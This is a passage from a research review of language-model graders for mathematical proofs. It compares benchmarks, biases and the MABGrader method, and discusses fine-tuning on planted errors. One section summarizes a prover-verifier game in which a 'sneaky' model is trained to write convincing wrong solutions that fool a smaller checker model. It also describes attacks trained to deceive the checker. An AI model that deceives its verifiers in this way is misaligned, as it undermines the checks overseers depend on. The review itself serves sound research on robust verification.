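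One flawed solution to Problem 5 contains an off-by-one mistake in the step that renumbers a sum. The experts gave it 5, but Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7 in all 16 attempts. In at least one attempt, it flagged the mistake but labelled it "a minor typographical error". The grade depends on how charitably one reads the line. The mistake could be just a miscopied index, in which case losing 2 points is harsh, or it could leave a real gap in the proof because the induction hypothesis no longer applies to the sum as written.

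These comments come from selected cases, and Ospanov and colleagues don't report how often each grader identified the planted errors. Because the location and type of every error are known, they could have counted how often a grader named the error and then, for those proofs alone, compared its deduction with the experts'. This would show whether a grader mainly misses errors or finds them but deducts too little, which are problems that would need different fixes.

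To find the causes of wrong grades on natural errors, Ma and colleagues studied their best grader, ProofGrader, which combines five runs of o3 with the reference solution and marking scheme. They read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs missed the human grade by two points or more. Large errors were about equally common in both directions, with 10.8% over-credited and 12.2% under-credited. If these percentages refer to all 435 proofs in ProofBench, they correspond to 47 and 53 proofs.

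ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced techniques, even when a central claim was false. It may have missed those errors. It also deducted too few marks for fatal errors, such as a broken reduction to a simpler case, because it treated them as minor gaps in justification.

With the under-credited proofs, the problem is more how many points to deduct than whether the grader finds the flaws. ProofGrader sometimes penalised an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, required justification for very small steps, or deducted points twice for one flaw. Deducting twice is the opposite of what Gemini did with the cupcakes. Markers also have to decide how much to deduct for the false rule about divisors in the √2 proof.

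Instructions alone can change how much graders deduct. Ma and colleagues gave three graders the same documents but told them either to apply the marking scheme flexibly or to follow it strictly and penalise any deviation. The strict instruction lowered each grader's average grade by about 0.3 or 0.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini became more accurate because they had been too generous. But o3 already had almost no bias, so the strict instruction made it too harsh and less accurate.

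They also split grading into two steps, in which the grader first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its main errors, then uses the list to choose a grade. This reduced o4-mini's bias from +0.8 to +0.3 and its RMSE from 1.82 to 1.65, but o3's RMSE rose from 1.27 to 1.38. A lenient grader may give more weight to errors when it has to write them down before choosing a grade. It may also find more errors, and these effects can't be separated using the scores alone.

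### Repeated grading and arguing for every grade

A majority vote over 16 attempts helped only a little. In the Full setting, it raised QWK by about 5% on average compared with a single attempt. GPT-5 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, but DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed at 0.63 and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.47 to 0.45. GPT-5's bias stayed at +1.0.

Voting reduces random variation, but these graders' main problem was a consistent lean towards high grades. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same grade in all its attempts on 38 of the 48 proofs, so voting could change few of its grades. The low temperature of 0.1 must have contributed to this consistency. Graders whose attempts varied more had more to gain. Averaging 16 attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's QWK from 0.57 to 0.68. The highest QWK overall was 0.69, which DeepSeek V4 Flash reached in the same way.

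Ma and colleagues found that averaging had a similarly modest effect on natural errors. Averaging five runs of o3 reduced its RMSE from 1.27 to 1.17 and didn't change its bias, which was already close to zero.

A panel of different models might not help much either. In the Full setting on Trojan-Bench(H), the grades of two models had a correlation of 0.64 on average, while a model's grades had an average correlation of only 0.50 with the experts' grades. The models tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel could agree on a wrong grade.

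Ospanov and colleagues had more success with a method called MABGrader, which makes the model consider low grades before it settles on a high one. For each grade from 0 to 7, the model writes the strongest case that the proof deserves it. The same model then rates the fairness of these cases on a scale from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1. After every case has one rating, the program chooses the case to rate next by computing

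average rating + c × √(2 ln t / N),

where t is the number of the current round, N is how many ratings the case already has, and c is a constant that the team set at 0.25. The first term favours cases that have done well, and the second favours cases with few ratings. The process ends after 16 ratings. This rule is a standard solution to the "multi-armed bandit" problem of dividing a limited number of tries among options of unknown value, which gives the method its name.

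| Grader | QWK, majority vote | QWK, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.2 | +0.2 |

For proofs worth 0, Gemini 3 Pro's grades went from an average of 2.6 points too high to 0.4. On the cupcake solution that it had given a 6, the case for 0 was that applying Hall's theorem to the wrong graph earns nothing, and this case won. Gemini could evidently identify the consequences of the error when prompted to argue for a low grade, so its earlier mistake was mainly that it deducted too few points.

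MABGrader removed almost all of Kimi's bias but raised its QWK only to 0.35, and its RMSE was still 2.65 points. These results suggest that Kimi often gave points to the wrong proofs even when its average score was about right.

Some of the improvement comes from the program choosing the lower grade when two cases tie. For the Problem 5 solution with the off-by-one mistake, the cases for 5 and 7 tied, and the tie-break alone produced 5, the grade the experts gave. This rule suits graders that are usually too generous, but Qwen3.5-27B ended up a full point too harsh.

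The bandit rule contributes less than the arguments do. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every case five times and picking the best gave a QWK of 0.56, almost the same as MABGrader's 0.57, but took 40 ratings instead of 16. The value of c was also chosen using the same 48 proofs, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

### Natural errors in university mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) studies graders on university mathematics, where standards are looser than the precise marking schemes used for competition proofs. Five models attempted 272 upper-undergraduate and early-graduate problems from ten fields, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours scoring the proofs as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, with 0.9 or higher counting as a pass. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

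Seven models then graded the proofs, using problem-specific marking schemes that the experts had revised. One of them, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had also written some of the proofs. The table shows three of the graders. Its last two columns are partly calculated from the published pass rates.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
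| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 211 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 181 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 258 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', so Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as the best aligned with them, but the rates match partly because its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 bad ones and fail about 83 good ones. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate is further from the experts', but it gives fewer wrong verdicts.

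Even GPT-5.2 Pro passed more than a third of the proofs that the experts failed. None of these proofs had planted errors, so graders are too lenient even when the flawed proofs aren't altered copies of correct solutions. The pass rates don't show whether the graders missed the errors. Many of the failed proofs had a score of 0.75, which experts often gave to a plausible argument with a subtle but fatal gap. A score of 0.9 means the only problems are in the exposition. A grader that found the gap but classified it as a problem of exposition would pass the proof, and so would a grader that missed the gap.

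The bias also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high, each equivalent to more than 2 points out of 7. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that graders reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous, while in complex analysis they penalise proofs for not spelling out routine steps, which experts accept.

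Differences in proof quality may explain part of this. The models wrote many bad proofs in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only 27.3% of the problems, so a lenient grader had many chances to give too much credit. In fields where most proofs are nearly perfect, there is little excess credit to give, so a grader is more likely to err by being too harsh. The combinatorics results also rest on few problems, apparently only 11 or perhaps 22, since the published pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh.

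Formatting had a small effect on some graders. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, so typesetting explains about 3% of the variation in their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

It is less clear whether graders favour proofs by models from their own family. In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro overscored its own proofs by 1.4 points on average but had almost no bias on o3's proofs. Differences between the proofs could explain part of that gap. When Gonzalez and colleagues controlled for human-judged quality and each grader's usual strictness, they found a same-family effect of at most about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale.

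They also conclude that more detailed marking schemes do little to improve grading, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. GPT-5.2 Pro graded by either a general expert standard or a stricter one that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. Its correlation with the experts was 0.69 under the expert standard and 0.67 under the stricter one. The experts had graded only by the expert standard, so a grader that followed the stricter rules perfectly should have agreed with them less. The small drop may mean that GPT-5.2 Pro mostly ignored the extra rules. ProofBench gives more direct evidence that a better scheme can help. There, having a marking scheme greatly reduced the graders' errors, and replacing the human graders' scheme with a newly generated one made o3 less accurate.

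## Whether flawed proofs can improve graders

Every proof with a planted error comes with a recorded verdict, so it could be used to train graders as well as test them. Before TROJAN, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had one model write convincing wrong solutions while a smaller model learned to reject them (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024).

### A game between a writer and a checker

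Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI wanted language models to write solutions that people can check. They used grade-school word problems with known answers, so a program could mark a solution right or wrong by comparing answers. They used two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, called the prover, was randomly assigned to be either "helpful" and write convincing correct solutions, or "sneaky" and write convincing wrong ones. The smaller model, called the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation.

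Training ran in rounds. At the start of each round, the verifier went back to its initial weights and learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem. If it scored the right solution V₁ and the wrong one V₂, training treated 1/(1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)) as the probability that it ranked the pair correctly, and increased that probability. The pairs included solutions by the provers of all earlier rounds, so each new verifier learned from the tricks that had fooled the previous ones.

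The prover then trained against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how far a solution's score was above or below the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

- A solution with a below-average score earned −1, whatever the role.
- A solution that scored above average and suited the role earned the difference.
- A solution that scored above average but didn't suit the role lost the same amount.

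For example, a sneaky prover's reward was 2 for a wrong solution that scored 2 points above average and −2 for a correct solution with the same score.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the prover's role, helpful or sneaky, first, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't suit it. With this reward, the verifier's robustness didn't improve steadily. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning what makes a solution correct. Planted errors in proofs carry the same risk. If most flawed proofs in a training set are reference solutions with a missing step, a grader can learn to recognise that pattern and little else.

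To measure robustness, the team trained new provers only to deceive each round's verifier, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps until they succeeded. This number generally rose from round to round. After the first round, no attack on verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 steps. Verifiers a thousandth of its size were less robust, and two of the three attacks on them kept working until the fifth round.

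Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust in later rounds. They suggest that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, although poorly chosen training settings could also be the cause. In TROJAN, the same model writes and criticises the flawed proofs.

The sneaky prover's errors also became more localised. GPT-4 rated short portions of the wrong solutions, and the average rating rose over the rounds while the worst portion's rating stayed very low. The typical late solution was mostly sound with one bad step, such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation. People given 45 seconds per solution also found the later ones harder to judge, but this was a pilot study with design flaws.

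This work covered only short solutions to one easy set of problems, not proofs. The method also needs an answer key, because a sneaky prover is rewarded only if a program can confirm that its solution is wrong, and a "prove that" problem has no final answer to compare. Later work on proofs has had to get its labels in other ways. DeepSeekMath-V2 started from expert scores, while TROJAN starts from a correct proof and records the flaws it introduces.

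### Fine-tuning on TROJAN's proofs

Ospanov and colleagues used the 200 proofs of Trojan-Bench(S) to fine-tune two graders, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. The training was supervised and used a fixed set of examples from both the Full and Blind settings, with no opponent that adapted as the grader improved. They updated all of the 9B model's weights, but for the 27B model they trained only a small set of added weights. Neither model reasoned at length before giving a grade.

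The training was very short. If each proof appeared once per setting, there were 400 examples. The team held back 5% for validation and went through the rest twice, using 16 examples per update, for a total of about 48 updates. That is enough to change how a model uses the grading scale, but unlikely to teach the model much mathematics.

Training raised QWK in the Full setting from 0.02 to 0.35 for the 9B grader and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the 27B grader, but agreement in the Blind setting stayed close to zero.

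These figures almost certainly refer to the 48 handmade proofs of Trojan-Bench(H), though the paper is unclear about this. The caption of the results table describes the comparison as "on TROJAN synthetic samples", but Ospanov and colleagues discuss the results as agreement with human grading. The untrained 9B grader's results are identical to those from an appendix experiment that used only USAMO 2025 for testing, and "USAMO 2025" is the paper's usual name for the handmade set. The phrase about synthetic samples also appears above the results on ProofBench, where it can only describe the training data.

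The error sizes support the same conclusion. The untrained 9B grader had an RMSE of 4.00 and a bias of +3.23, so removing the bias leaves a spread of √(4.00² − 3.23²), or about 2.4 points. GPT-4o, which gave nearly every proof close to full marks, had a remaining spread of 2.3 points on the handmade proofs but only 1.3 on the full synthetic set.

A grader that gives every proof the same grade has a leftover spread equal to the spread of the true grades, so the true grades in the handmade set must have a spread of about 2.3 points. Their average is close to 4. A program that gave every proof a 4 would have an RMSE of about 2.3, almost no bias and a QWK of 0. The trained graders did only slightly better than this program in the Full setting and slightly worse in the Blind setting.

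| Grader and setting | RMSE before | RMSE after | Bias before | Bias after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9B, Full | 4.00 | 2.08 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| 27B, Full | 2.98 | 2.10 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| 9B, Blind | 2.52 | 2.40 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 27B, Blind | 4.12 | 2.50 | −3.4 | +0.2 |

For the 9B grader in the Full setting, lower bias accounts for nearly 90% of the drop in average squared error, so the training mainly stopped it from giving almost every proof full marks. The 27B grader also improved in other ways, since lower bias accounts for only about 40% of its drop in error.

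Letting the models reason before they answer may help more than this training does. In the main evaluation, which used thinking modes by default, the untrained 27B grader reached a QWK of 0.45 in the Blind setting, compared with 0.06 for the trained version without thinking. The untrained 9B grader reached 0.31 in the Full setting, close to the trained version's 0.35, although the untrained grader's grades were still 2 points too high on average. Ospanov and colleagues don't report results for a trained grader with thinking enabled, so it isn't clear whether the two gains would add up.

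### Familiar problems and natural errors

The training set and the test share the six USAMO 2025 problems, along with their reference solutions and marking schemes, but contain different flawed proofs. The handmade proofs stay so close to the reference solutions that training on those solutions exposes a grader to most of the test.

Without the USAMO 2025 proofs, training raised the 9B grader's QWK to 0.23 instead of 0.35. Its RMSE was 2.19 and its bias +0.2, so training still made it less generous. With only 48 test proofs, a correlation of 0.23 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.48, so the result is compatible with either a useful gain in agreement on new problems or no gain.

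Ma and colleagues' ProofBench gives better evidence because its errors are natural and other experts graded its proofs. Ospanov and colleagues excluded any overlap with the training set, though they don't say how many proofs remained.

| Grader and setting | QWK before | QWK after | RMSE before | RMSE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9B, Full | 0.70 | 0.79 | 2.29 | 1.50 |
| 27B, Full | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.44 |
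| 9B, Blind | 0.47 | 0.53 | 3.16 | 2.32 |
| 27B, Blind | 0.49 | 0.48 | 3.08 | 2.36 |

The RMSE fell in all four cases. The leftover spread also fell, so the training did more than shift every grade down. Agreement improved for the smaller grader. This is the strongest result in favour of training on planted errors, and Ospanov and colleagues take it as a sign that planted and natural errors overlap in practice even though their distributions differ.

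The 27B grader's results are harder to interpret. In the Full setting, its average squared error fell by 37%, but its QWK hardly changed. For QWK to stay nearly the same, the error expected from random pairing must have fallen too, from about 16 to about 11. The true grades didn't change, so the trained grader must have given fewer extreme grades. This reduces large misses but doesn't show that the grader got better at finding errors.

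Given the same documents, the untrained 9B grader also scored 0.70 on ProofBench and 0.02 on the handmade proofs. It could separate good attempts from bad ones when the two looked different, but not when every flawed proof was a near-copy of the reference solution. The mix of grades in the two sets probably explains part of the gap.

Two comparisons would help to explain the gains, but Ospanov and colleagues report neither. Another copy of the grader could train on 200 naturally flawed proofs with expert grades, or on TROJAN's proofs with the grades shuffled. If shuffled grades worked almost as well as the original ones, the benefit would come from learning the format and the usual range of grades. The experts' audit of 50 TROJAN proofs gave an RMSE of 1.20, so some of the labels are off by more than a point, which would limit what even a perfect learner could gain from them.

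### When planted errors fail to teach

A study of arithmetic and Sudoku gives reason to doubt that practice on planted errors carries over to natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to notice and fix mistakes in the middle of their own work. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars. Engineers add artificial drift to the training data because a car trained only on perfect driving doesn't learn to recover when it drifts.

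The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The models were versions of Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the training data, 80% of the worked solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four planted errors. For instance, one multiplication includes the step 9872 + 86380 = 96252. The planted version gives 106252, followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct sum. The models were trained to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

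These models did little or no better at multiplication than models trained only on correct solutions. At Sudoku, Qwen and Llama improved by roughly 10 percentage points, and Gemma didn't improve.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut off solutions right after their first error and had the trained model continue them. Some of the errors were planted, and others occurred naturally in solutions by a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the model flagged a mistake at the next step.

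| Model and task | Planted errors | Natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, where Qwen still detected most natural errors, the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Models often flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

Wu and colleagues checked, for multiplication, whether the method failed because the planted errors were of the wrong kind. They took 100 natural errors per model and generated 10,000 planted candidates at the same step. The candidates included the exact wrong line for at least 95% of the natural errors, which counts against that explanation. They also considered whether checking a step was too hard for the models, but the method failed even where checking was much easier than solving.

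They conclude that planted and natural errors differ in where they occur. A planted error is put at a random step, usually one that the model would have got right, so it stands out. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and the same calculation may then lead it to accept the result. Training on every kind of error doesn't remove this difference.

This result is less worrying for grading, for several reasons. A grader is asked to look for errors, whereas these models had to interrupt their own work without a prompt. A grader also usually reads someone else's proof, so it may not have the same blind spots as the author. The models were tiny by current standards, and a wrong digit in a long sum isn't much like a misapplied theorem.

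The mismatch could still matter for TROJAN. Claude plants errors where the marking scheme says to deduct points, which may not be where contestants or models go wrong. The gains on ProofBench suggest that some of the training carries over, but those gains are in grading, whereas Wu and colleagues measured whether a model noticed a particular error. A grader could lower its grades sensibly without noticing more errors. The same kind of test would work for a grader trained on planted errors. It would read proofs of the same problems, some with planted errors and some with natural ones, and the experimenters would count how many of each kind it named.

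### Training on natural attempts

The grader in DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids much of this mismatch because it learned from proofs that models wrote while trying to solve the problems. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring the grader's scores closer to the experts'. The grader's scores served as rewards for a proof-writing model, and as that model improved, its newer attempts gave the grader harder training material. This resembles Kirchner and colleagues' game, except that the flawed proofs come from genuine attempts to solve the problems instead of a sneaky prover's deliberate deception.

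Training a grader on naturally occurring errors takes expert time and gives little control over which errors appear. If the proof writer rarely makes a certain kind of mistake, the grader gets little practice catching it, even though another writer may make it often. Planted errors could fill such gaps.

Flawed proofs might also make it easier to penalise invented issues in a grader's report, which Shao and colleagues needed a second model to detect. The location of a planted error is recorded, so a check only has to compare the report with that record. The check would be imperfect because a damaged proof may also contain unplanned mistakes, and a grader that reports one of those is right. Ospanov and colleagues trained on such records but published only the accuracy of the grades, so it isn't known whether their graders became better at naming the errors.

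Neither team trained one grader on planted errors and another on the same number of natural ones. That would be the most direct comparison. Training graders on different mixes of the two would show whether planted errors still help when natural ones are available.

### Better grading without training

Flawed proofs can also improve graders indirectly, by helping developers find biases to correct. Most graders scored the handmade proofs too generously, and MABGrader counters this by making the model argue for every possible grade. Ospanov and colleagues report that it beats Ma and colleagues' ProofGrader by 26.4% in QWK.

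That figure is the average of four relative gains, one for each base model, over the ProofGrader prompt with a majority vote of 16 attempts.

| Base model | QWK, ProofGrader prompt | QWK, MABGrader | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 30% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best base model, gained nothing. It was already too harsh, so it didn't need a method that gives more weight to low grades. Relative gains also look larger when the starting score is low. Kimi's 30% is a rise of only 0.08, and the average rise across the four models is 0.10. The reported 14% fall in error is also an average of four figures, ranging from 4% to 28%. The comparison omits o3, the model used in Ma and colleagues' best grader, so it tests their prompt but not their full system.

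MABGrader also makes more calls to the model than the vote does. It makes 24, eight to write the arguments and 16 to rate them, while the vote makes 16.

The selection rule can't help much, because the program uses the first eight of its 16 ratings to rate each argument once. How it allocates the other eight depends on c, which scales the bonus for arguments with few ratings. Suppose the best argument always gets the top rating, which converts to 1, and the runner-up always gets 0.75. In round 9, both have one rating. With the standard value c = 1, each bonus is about 2.1, much larger than the difference between the ratings. After the best argument gets one more rating, its bonus falls to about 1.5, and the runner-up overtakes it in round 10. With c = 0.25, the bonuses start at about 0.5, and the best argument gets three more ratings before the runner-up gets its second.

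Ospanov and colleagues chose 0.25 after trying five values with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the handmade proofs. QWK ranged from 0.61 to 0.66, and the four rejected values all did slightly worse than the ProofGrader prompt. The paper gives the bias for 0.25 as −0.60 in one table and −1.04 in another, for what appears to be the same run. If −1.04 is right, MABGrader made the grader harsher than it already was.

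The paper is also inconsistent about ties. In a case study, the program chooses the lower grade, but according to the main text it chooses at random. The difference matters because the method's main benefit is lower grades.

Results on Trojan-Bench(S) suggest that the gains don't depend entirely on settings chosen for the handmade proofs. Compared with a majority vote using the standard prompt, MABGrader raised QWK from 0.54 to 0.58 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 0.36 to 0.49 for Kimi and from 0.41 to 0.53 for Qwen3.5-27B. The test isn't fully independent, because the labels in that set are target grades and 48 of its proofs concern the same six problems. Ospanov and colleagues don't report results for MABGrader on natural errors.

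Ospanov and colleagues suggest adapting MABGrader to the Blind setting by having the grader first write an outline of the expected proof and use it in place of the reference solution, but they haven't tested this.
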